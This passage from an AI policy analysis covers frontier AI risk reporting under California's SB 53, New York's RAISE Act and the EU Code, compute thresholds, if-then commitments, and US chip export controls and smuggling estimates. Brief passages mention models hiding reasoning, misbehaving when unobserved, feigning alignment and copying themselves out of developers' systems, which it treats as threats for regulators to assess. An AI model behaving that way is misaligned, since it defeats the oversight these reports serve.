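Companies' acceptance of a measure doesn't make it bad, and some of these measures work against the companies' interests. Whistleblowers can expose dangers that an employer would prefer to hide. Winter and Bullock also criticised a 2025 proposal to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill. They objected that Congress probably wouldn't have replaced the state laws with anything.

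The objection applies more strongly to the delay than to the measures. While a government prepares, AI companies grow richer, and hospitals and ministries come to depend on their products, so binding rules may become harder to pass every year. Winter and Bullock warn that regulation is hard to undo. But a lack of regulation can also become hard to undo, which leaves the government with fewer options than it started with.

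A government could also misuse its new capacity. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They say the US Department of War appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. They suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, but their main answer is that testing, hiring and reporting give a government little power to hurt anyone, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies.

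The first half of that answer is mostly right. An agency that is good at finding dangerous capabilities isn't much use for oppression, although a list of what each company has built would help a government that wanted to seize the best systems. The second half is weaker because Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by Congress and the White House, and White House oversight is no protection if the White House is the likely abuser. A reader of Bullock's article raised a related problem, that a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 had let the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. More capacity is safer in an agency whose staff a president can't easily replace, and American law now seems to provide fewer such agencies.

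The most serious objection is that the strategy doesn't tell a government when to use the options it has kept open. Winter and Bullock would regulate if it clearly became necessary to deal with an intolerable risk to public safety or national security, but Bullock concedes that people will disagree about when AI has reached that point. Unlike the holder of a financial option, a government has no price to watch and no known expiry date. If MIRI is right, the option may expire before most people realise they need it.

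The essay mentions one tool that could help, the if-then commitment, a rule that legislators write in advance and that takes effect only when a stated condition occurs. Such a rule gives up some flexibility, and, as Sarma and colleagues describe, thresholds chosen years ahead often turn out to be wrong.

A government could instead commit in advance to making a decision. For example, if its own tests show that a model can plan an attack on a power grid without expert help, the law could give a named official 30 days to either restrict the model or publish her reasons for not doing so. She might still decide badly, but she would be publicly accountable for doing nothing. Legislators could also debate the triggering condition now, while no particular company's product depends on the answer.

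## Writing a recommendation that someone can carry out

A policy objective leaves open who has to do what, and by when, whereas a law that gives a named official 30 days to act makes this clear. For example, few officials would object to the goal that governments should know the risks of AI models that companies use only internally, but most wouldn't know what to do about it.

The objective matters because AI companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), an IAPS guide, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. An early version was available inside Anthropic from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. Internal models may have access to the code that trains their successors,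 and some employees use versions without the usual safeguards, but outsiders see very little of this.

To turn the objective into a recommendation, an adviser has to specify which body should act, what legal authority it has, which instrument it should use, who will pay for and staff the work, when it is due, and how to tell whether it succeeded.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

When a recommendation doesn't name who must act, each agency can assume that another will. California and New York chose different bodies for the same job. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, large AI companies send summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, they will send them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. An emergency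 office is used to acting fast, while a financial regulator probably has more practice reading confidential reports from reluctant companies. Institutes choose their audience in a similar way. IAPS wrote its memo *After Mythos* for a White House that was weighing executive action, but its reporting guide is mainly for the safety teams at AI companies, because they produce the evidence.

A policy without secure legal authority can be undone quickly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and LawAI described it at the time as the most significant AI policy measure in the United States. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A statute takes longer to pass but is harder to repeal. The RAISE Act allows New York's office to make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so an adviser who wants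 more detailed reports can take her proposal to the office without needing a new bill.

A recommendation can sometimes rely on authority that already exists but that nobody has used, so an official can agree to it without asking a legislature. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed that states exchange confidential safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulation. The RAISE Act lets the office pass reports to other government bodies at its discretion.

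The choice of instrument affects how much a company can leave out. Both state laws require large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", their own plan for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a company can comply with one that commits it to very little. An adviser who wants fuller reports could ask for an amendment, a regulation or a template, which needs no vote but which companies are free to ignore.

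Money and staff are easy to forget because a bill can pass without them. SB 53 provides for a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its AI oversight office, which makes the office's budget safer. Staff are harder to find, and Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the first hire in September, little more than three months before the law takes effect. In November the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Delaney and colleagues concede that the value of the reports depends on whether regulators can assess them, and a handful of officials may struggle to assess the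 safety tests of every leading AI company.

A recommendation should also make clear who sets each deadline. Both states ask for a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the company can choose the alternative schedule and notify the state, while in New York the office has to agree to it. Delaney and colleagues describe the two laws as substantially identical, but the laws differ in who controls the deadline.

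Even a firm three-month reporting deadline is slow. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after internal use began. If reports are due every 91 days, the chance that one falls due within those 42 days is 42/91, or 46 per cent. A regulator relying on quarterly reports would therefore more likely than not have learned about the model from the announcement.

An adviser also has to define success. Counting reports isn't enough, because a company can file on time and reveal nothing. A better test is to compare a company's announcement of a new model with what the office already knew. If officials first learn about a dangerous capability from a press release, the policy has failed. Writing down the test also exposes hidden assumptions. CSET's guiding questions for policy proposals are meant to do this more systematically.

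This test doesn't work for models that companies never announce, so someone from outside has to examine those. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a report is hard to check without access to the models and the systems around them, and SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation. Companies sometimes agree to it anyway. METR has since compared the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which let it examine their strongest unreleased systems.

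### One report for three sets of rules

Delaney and colleagues wanted companies to be able to satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI with one report. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
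| What they cover on internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | How the model has been used, including to develop other models |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027 |

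The European case is the least certain. The AI Act doesn't state explicitly whether internal use counts, and the Code binds only its signatories. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a long transition for older models, which leaves further gaps. But more laws are coming, including an Illinois law that starts in 2027, listed in Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Each new law gives companies another reason to adopt a common format.

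The guide's most important design choice concerns which models to report on. The two state laws use the computing power that went into training. Delaney and colleagues chose relative risk, and have a company ask three questions:

1. Is the system riskier than anything the company has released? It could be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have learned in a new way that makes misaligned goals harder to rule out. If it isn't riskier, the company owes only whatever the law already requires.
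2. Does the system undermine the company's last *safety case*, its structured argument that internal use is acceptably safe? If so, the company sends a new or revised one within 14 days.
3. If not, have three months passed since the last report? Then the company sends an update, which can be short.

For Mythos Preview, the 14-day deadline would have fallen on about March 10, four weeks before the announcement. The scope rule is better than a compute threshold at catching small but dangerous models. But the company judges the risk itself. It also compares its internal models only with its own public ones, so a reckless company that releases everything at once would have less to report than a careful one that holds its best model back.

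The safety case has to cover both models that misbehave on their own and employees who steal or misuse them. For each threat, the guide includes questions about means, motive and opportunity.

| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves | Can it hack, do AI research or hide its reasoning? | Does it misbehave when it seems to be unobserved? | What can it access, and would monitoring catch it? |
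| An employee misuses it | How much more does it help with weapons than public models do? | How does the company vet staff and handle violations? | How many people have access, including to versions without safeguards? |

Arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm weaken fastest, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity are strongest when people regularly test the company's controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, since a very capable model with broad access will have both the means and the opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, because models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' goals.

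A description of how a company catches disloyal employees would help a disloyal employee avoid detection, so the guide puts that half of the report in a confidential annex for the regulator. The other half is more suitable for a public summary. Each report should also give the strongest arguments against its conclusion and explain why any of the recommended evidence is missing. A regulator with few technical staff may find this especially useful for deciding where to start asking questions.

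Companies have to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI already poses, rather than show that the risk is zero. This keeps the task manageable, but it means the standard loosens as public models become more dangerous.

### When the measure drifts from the aim

A rule needs something that officials can measure, and this is rarely what the legislature cares about. LawAI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the term *governance misspecification* for cases where a rule relies on a stand-in, or proxy, that fails to serve the rule's purpose. A misspecified rule covers things it shouldn't, misses things it should cover, or both.

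Proxies are often worth having anyway. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a proxy for safe driving. It forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it much more easily than an instruction to drive safely.

A rule that is defined too narrowly can fail when someone exploits the gap or the technology changes. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which didn't legally count as being in orbit. The American home-taping law of 1992, which Winter and Bullock also cite, put royalties on digital recorders but excluded recordings on computer drives. A court later found that the law didn't cover an early MP3 player that copied its music from a computer. Nevada made the opposite mistake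 in 2011. It defined self-driving cars so broadly that ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance qualified, and the legislature had to replace the law.

The closest precedent for AI is the American limit on exporting supercomputers. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. By the end of 2000 it had raised the limit six times, to 85 billion, because commercially available computers kept getting faster. On average, the limit nearly doubled every year. By 2000 buyers could also link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit no longer denied them much computing power. The government still used the same measure until 2006.

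### The threshold of 10^26 operations

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. The operation count is a proxy for dangerous abilities. It is especially useful because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can test what the model will be able to do.

Its weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take, after *t* years,

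10^26 / 3^*t*.

After two years, a developer could match a model trained at the legal threshold of 10^26 operations using a ninth of that computing power, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Neither law would treat the new model as a frontier model.

Nobody knows the rate precisely, but threefold a year is a reasonable round figure. LawAI reports that the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a 200-fold drop. If a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years, cheaper hardware explains a factor of four and better methods explain the remaining factor of 50, or about 2.7 a year. The rate may differ for today's language models. The two-year figure would be 2.5 × 10^25 with a twofold annual fall and 4 × 10^24 with a fivefold one.

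Whether this makes the threshold bad depends on its purpose. The California legislature wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, and a fixed number does that reasonably well as long as the leading companies keep using more computing power. The legislature also stated in the law that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, which may require new legislation.

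Covering every model above a fixed level of danger requires a threshold that falls over time. If the American threshold of 10^26 operations fell threefold a year, it would reach 1.2 × 10^24 after four years and might then apply to many small developers and university laboratories. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumed systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a level the American threshold would reach in about two years at that rate.

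The legal threshold also excludes the computing power a model uses while it works on a problem, so a company can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer without bringing it any closer to the threshold.

Annual revenue is a second proxy, since only developers with more than $500 million must report on internal use. Revenue is a sensible measure of which companies can afford the paperwork, but a company that uses its models only internally may have little revenue. The test could therefore exempt the kind of company that regulators know least about. If the aim is to know about internal models, spending on computing power would be a better test.

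LawAI recommends avoiding proxies where possible, stating the rule's purpose in its text, reviewing whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and updating the rule quickly. It warns that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. New York can follow only some of this advice. Its office can make rules, but the 10^26 figure is in the statute, so only the legislature can change it. The office can recommend changes in a yearly report, the first of which isn't due until 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when SB 53 became law in September 2025 will take about 8 × 10^24 by then.

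A compute threshold works best as a first filter. It can determine which companies have to test their models, and the test results can then determine what else those companies have to do.

### Triggers and if-then commitments

In 2024, Holden Karnofsky made the case for if-then commitments, which are duties that depend on a test result. If a model could guide a novice through building a biological weapon, for example, its developer would need strong protection against theft and misuse, and would have to delay the model until that protection was ready. People who doubted that AI would become so capable could still agree on what to do if it did.

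*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes triggers of this kind in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with firm commitments to withhold models that lack the required safeguards. But one of Anthropic's conditions allows weaker safeguards if another developer passes the same threshold without them. The EU Code limits such flexibility a little. CSET explains that signatories choose how much risk to accept but must set the criteria in advance, so they can't relax them just before a release.

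When Sarma and colleagues warned against automatic "trip wires", they were thinking of past milestones that carried no legal duty to act. Governments responded weakly to those milestones, which is good evidence that they don't act on impressive test scores alone, but much weaker evidence that they would fail to carry out a response they had already written into law.

A better reason for caution is that the right milestone is hard to choose. A trigger, like any other proxy, can drift from its purpose. In 2020 researchers introduced MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which human experts score about 90 per cent. GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent. If Congress had decided in 2020 to require a licence for any model that scored above 85 per cent, GPT-4 would have needed one in 2023, when it scored 86.4 per cent, and many other leading models would soon have followed. It also isn't clear what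 GPT-4's score meant. Researchers found that it could correctly guess missing answer options 57 per cent of the time, so it may have seen some of the test during training.

Some reporting triggers come too late. Under both state laws, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, New York's 72-hour reporting requirement would probably not apply unless someone was hurt or killed. An adviser who wants governments to know about such risks should recommend that theft alone trigger a report.

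In an if-then commitment, the burden of the response matters as much as the condition that triggers it. The 14-day rule in the IAPS guide leads only to a report, so a false alarm loses a safety team a few weeks. Halting development is far more burdensome, which gives a company a strong motive to argue that its model falls just short of the threshold. Sensitive triggers therefore suit lighter responses such as reports and outside tests, while a halt should require stronger evidence.

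### A registry of planned responses

A company's trigger gives other organisations little guidance on how to respond. Suppose a model copies itself out of its developer's systems but can't improve itself further. The developer, the cloud provider hosting the copy and the government would each need to know what the others would do. Mengesha worries that they would not have discussed this beforehand.

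The paper's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, with scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to shut something down. The scenarios could be public, but access to the plans might be limited to the participants and the authority.

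Mengesha cites experiments in which players can pay to avert a shared climate disaster. Even though the players want to avoid the disaster, cooperation collapses when they don't know where the danger threshold lies. Mengesha attributes this to doubts about what the other players will do, which a registry could reduce. But a registry would leave the uncertainty about the threshold in place, so the experiments are stronger evidence that the problem exists than that a registry would solve it.

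Companies also have reasons not to file a useful plan. Planning is expensive, and a company that keeps its intentions vague has more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, public computing power or government contracts. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they fail to act when a trigger they chose occurs. On its own, a bond would encourage them to choose triggers that will never occur, so the authority would also have to judge the quality of the plans.

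The proposal has a clear policy instrument, and emergency drills could show whether it works. It still needs a specific authority with the power, money and staff to carry it out. New York's office could start a small version. The RAISE Act already makes large developers describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, and it allows the office to consider further reporting requirements. The office could give every large developer the same few scenarios, ask for plans by a fixed date and compare the answers. The Act doesn't cover power companies, or cloud providers that don't develop frontier models, so an adviser would have to find another body with the authority to ask them for plans.

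## Worked example: controls on AI chip exports

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Policy institutes had studied the idea for about three years, and they have proposed ways to tighten and enforce the controls ever since. The case for the controls depends on five claims:

1. Frontier AI takes very large numbers of specialised chips.
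2. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and allied countries, make these chips and the machines that produce them.
3. Governments can therefore decide who gets the chips.
4. With fewer chips, Chinese developers will fall further behind.
5. The world, or at least the United States, is better off if they do.

An official can accept what this argument says about the chip industry and still doubt what it says about China.

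### Machines before chips

CSET did much of the early work. Its 2020 paper *AI Chips*, by Khan and Mann, explained why developers need special hardware. AI chips are very efficient at the calculations that neural networks require and inefficient at others, so a developer without them pays far more for the same training run.

Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, had already identified photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, as the supply chain's main bottleneck. Only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the essential machines. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, calculated that American companies had 47 per cent of the overall market for chipmaking equipment, Japanese companies 30 per cent and Dutch companies 17 per cent. The key lithography machines cost $116 million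 each, and a single firm made them. It produced only a few dozen a year, which makes them much harder to smuggle than chips.

Flynn therefore wanted Washington to control the machines first and warned that controls on chips alone would backfire. Such controls had backfired before, when they kept Intel from supplying processors for China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer and China used its own. TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world for two years, and Chinese chip designers gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that would otherwise have gone to Intel.

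Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, turned this reasoning into a decision tree. The United States and its allies would start by denying China the equipment, materials and software that advanced chip factories need. If that worked, China would have to keep importing its best chips, and they could refuse sales to the Chinese military or for uses such as designing nuclear weapons. If it failed, they could fall back on restricting the software and intellectual property for designing chips. Khan recommended that they broadly permit chip sales for peaceful commercial use, because China's dependence on imported chips would give them leverage only while China kept buying.

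### What reached the October 2022 rule

The rule did more than Khan had advised. The American controls ban exports to China of AI chips above a performance threshold, limit Chinese designers' access to foreign factories, and restrict exports of equipment, components and design software, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington (CSIS, 2025) calls the rule a reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy. Earlier controls had not covered graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, according to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, and officials had approved most licence applications for the goods that were covered.

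The public evidence that CSET shaped the rule is circumstantial. The equipment controls match its advice, but the law firm MassPoint points out that a congressional commission on AI had also recommended them. Tarun Chhabra, who co-wrote a CSET paper in early 2020, later worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council. Officials therefore probably knew the research, but this doesn't show that it changed their minds.

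CSET's data may have mattered more than its recommendations. A few weeks before the rule, The Wire China's *Semiconductor Shakeup* (2022) cited a CSET analysis of Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. In those records, almost all the AI chips the military bought came from American companies, always through a Chinese intermediary. A ban on sales to the military achieves little if the military never buys directly, so the finding undermined Khan's proposal to control chips by user and supported a ban on sales to all of China, which the US government adopted.

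The broader ban also changed the aim. Khan wanted China to keep buying so that the United States could threaten to stop selling, while the October rule was meant to deny China the chips altogether. A government can't fully pursue both aims with the same chip, and the United States has moved back and forth between them.

### Four years of revisions

The 2022 rule had a loophole, as any rule based on a proxy can. It defined forbidden chips by their processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling. CSIS reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, judged these chips "nearly comparable" for training AI models. BIS took a year to respond with its October 2023 revision, which covered many more chips and machines. A related requirement made companies get a licence to sell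 to Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much wider rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries and companies that accepted security conditions access to large clusters of chips. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. A year later, BIS had to issue guidance explaining that the older rule on Chinese-owned firms abroad still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

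Policy on individual chips changed even faster. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule, and China imported almost $18 billion worth. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration halted sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

The more powerful H200 followed. Until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence to sell such chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review, on these conditions among others:

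- shipments of a chip to China total no more than half of the shipments to American customers;
- the sales don't delay any American customer's order;
- an independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment;
- the Chinese buyer screens everyone who uses the chips remotely.

Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July he told Congress that exports had been minimal, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. By then, the new policy had affected China's supply of chips much less than it had affected what companies could apply to do.

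On November 16, 2026, BIS announced a 132-page interim rule that tightens the controls again. The rule covers foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. It also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

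Congress has moved in the same direction. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bill contains three export control measures, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment. The bill still needed final votes in both chambers on December 9, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). If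 it passes, a president will no longer be able to allow Blackwell sales by issuing a new rule, as happened with the H200.

### Counting smuggled chips

Institutes soon moved from asking which chips to control to asking how many were getting through. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, or perhaps a few thousand. It thought a determined effort could bring in thousands or tens of thousands a year. A developer needed about that many to train a frontier model, so CNAS hoped enforcement could hold smuggling to tens or hundreds a year.

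Two years later the problem looked much bigger. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The estimate came from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result and repeats the process many times. The model included two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in other countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a genuine cloud company abroad, order large volumes from server makers and divert part of each order. Many of the inputs came from news reports. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000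 chips, though they considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Even the lowest estimate, 10,000 chips, is far above the few hundred a year that CNAS had hoped for, so enforcement was failing. The effect on Chinese AI is much less certain. The smuggled chips could have made up anything from 1 to 40 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a median estimate of 10 per cent.

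*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, extended the count to the end of 2025 and made two estimates. The first started with alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each might handle. Both estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

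| Estimate | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks, because the resale estimate's number of sellers and most of its sales volumes come from the CNAS model. The diversion estimate depends heavily on two cases. Accusations involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the listed allegations. Much of this has yet to be proven in court. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch put the share that is detected at between 10 and 80 per cent.

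### From an estimate to a proposal

The 2023 CNAS paper shows how an institute can narrow a broad aim. It began with a long list of ideas and ranked them on four criteria. A measure should scale without much government effort, need no new money from Congress, focus on the point of sale, and work wherever the chips end up. The authors then consulted export control experts to filter the list.

Their first recommendation was a registry of exported chips and random inspections. If *S* controlled chips exist and smugglers have taken *N* of them, the number of inspections needed to find at least one missing chip with probability *p* is

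ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*).

If 10,000 of the world's million chips were smuggled, 229 random inspections would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Repeating this every six months would take 458 inspections a year. CNAS estimated that a programme able to inspect 30,000 chips a year would cost $10 million to $12 million.

The formula is sound, but the paper doesn't use it to test its own target. To detect 100 smuggled chips in a million with the same confidence, BIS would need about 23,000 inspections every six months, more than the programme could handle. The programme could have shown Washington that smuggling was out of control, which would have been valuable in 2024, but it couldn't have confirmed that smuggling was down to a harmless level.

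*Location verification* would check a chip's location electronically. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and mainland China is farther than that. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, since the network may be congested. The owner therefore has to prove that the chip is somewhere permitted, and a chip that stops answering gives BIS a reason to investigate. Grunewald and Fist suggested that BIS make such proof a condition of importing chips.

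In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, objected that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

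The bill may also achieve less than the proposal. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but anyone can check her points against the bill's text. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require either electronic verification or "periodic" audits of the buyer's premises. A smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can bring the chips back for the day or show them someone else's. An official who wanted to avoid a fight with Nvidia could choose the audits and still comply with the law.

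The other proposals concern people and money. In 2023 CNAS proposed an extra $57 million a year for BIS, although this didn't meet its own criterion that recommendations should require nothing from Congress. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist backed a White House request to raise the bureau's budget from $191 million to $313 million. They calculated that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double what BIS spent on enforcement in a year.

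They also proposed paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Each reward is between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalty, so the tips led to penalties of roughly $7 billion to $22 billion. Smuggling on this scale requires salespeople, shippers and data centre staff, so there should be plenty of potential informants. Revenue from the penalties is less certain, because a shell company in Malaysia may have nothing to seize, whereas most companies that the commission fines have American assets.

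| Proposal | Proposed by | Position on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control chipmaking equipment | Khan, Flynn | Law since October 2022, with more in the defence bill |
| Control large purchases of cloud computing | Khan | In the BIS rule of November 2026 |
| Screen large buyers | CNAS | Partly in the BIS rules of 2026 |
| Verify chips' location | Grunewald and Fist | In the defence bill |
| Reward whistleblowers | Grunewald and Fist | Senate bill introduced in April 2025, separate from the three in the defence bill |
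| Enlarge the BIS budget | CNAS, Grunewald and Fist | Depends on Congress's yearly spending decisions |

The institutes shouldn't get too much credit for these measures. Members of Congress had introduced the whistleblower bill and the Chip Security Act before Grunewald and Fist published their paper in June 2025, and the budget figure came from the White House. The paper did, however, give the measures' supporters an estimate of the problem.

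### Chinese factories and cheaper training

Critics argue that the controls have pushed China to make its own chips, as Flynn feared. Wilse-Samson reports in *High Technology Competition* that Chinese state media declared a campaign for technological self-reliance within weeks of the October 2022 rule, and that a state investment fund later raised more than $47 billion. In early 2021, by Khan's account, Chinese factories could make a few 14-nanometre chips, three generations behind the best. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.) In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made on older lithography machines. Taiwan's TSMC was making 3-nanometre chips by 2023, so the gap had narrowed to two generations despite the controls.

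However, China was already giving its chip industry about $15 billion a year when Khan wrote, nearly two years before the rule, so at least part of the drive for self-reliance would have happened anyway. Being able to make a chip also doesn't mean being able to make millions of them cheaply, and SMIC's yields, the share of chips that work, were reportedly low. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* concludes that the equipment controls have significantly set back China's production of AI chips. The demand for smuggled chips supports this, because few people would pay a premium for illegal Nvidia hardware if Huawei could supply something as good. Grunewald and Fist counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China with known hardware, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips.

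Another criticism is that Chinese developers don't need so many chips, which DeepSeek's cheap training run seemed to prove in early 2025. Defenders of the controls reply that an American company with ten times as many chips can use the same efficient methods and stay ahead. This reply is partly right, but it implies a bigger lead than the United States has.

If computing needs fall threefold a year, as assumed above for the legal thresholds, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's computing power can match the leader's current model after log₃ *k* years, or sooner if its own supply of chips is growing. By Epoch's estimate of smuggling, China had about 9 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and would have had about 6 per cent without smuggled chips. Yet the AI Futures Project found Chinese models about six months behind in 2026, and Kaltheuner put the gap between the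 best models and the next tier at three or four months. In the formula, a six-month lag means that the leader has only 1.7 times as much computing power.

Several things could explain this. Chinese companies may concentrate their chips on a few training runs, while American ones use much of their computing power to serve customers. Chinese companies can also learn from published research and train on the output of American models, and they have rented chips abroad, which counts of chips inside China leave out. The comparison also covers only released models, and American companies hold back some of their best systems. An adviser needs to know which reason matters most, because stricter limits on chips would do little to prevent copying.

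The controls may limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit how good its best model is. Each user and AI agent takes up computing power, so a country short of chips could have an excellent model but run far fewer copies of it. If AI systems start to do most AI research, the number of copies will also determine how fast that research goes, and a six-month lag could grow. When the 2022 rule was issued, it was too early for anyone to have tested this argument.

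### Rented chips and lost sales

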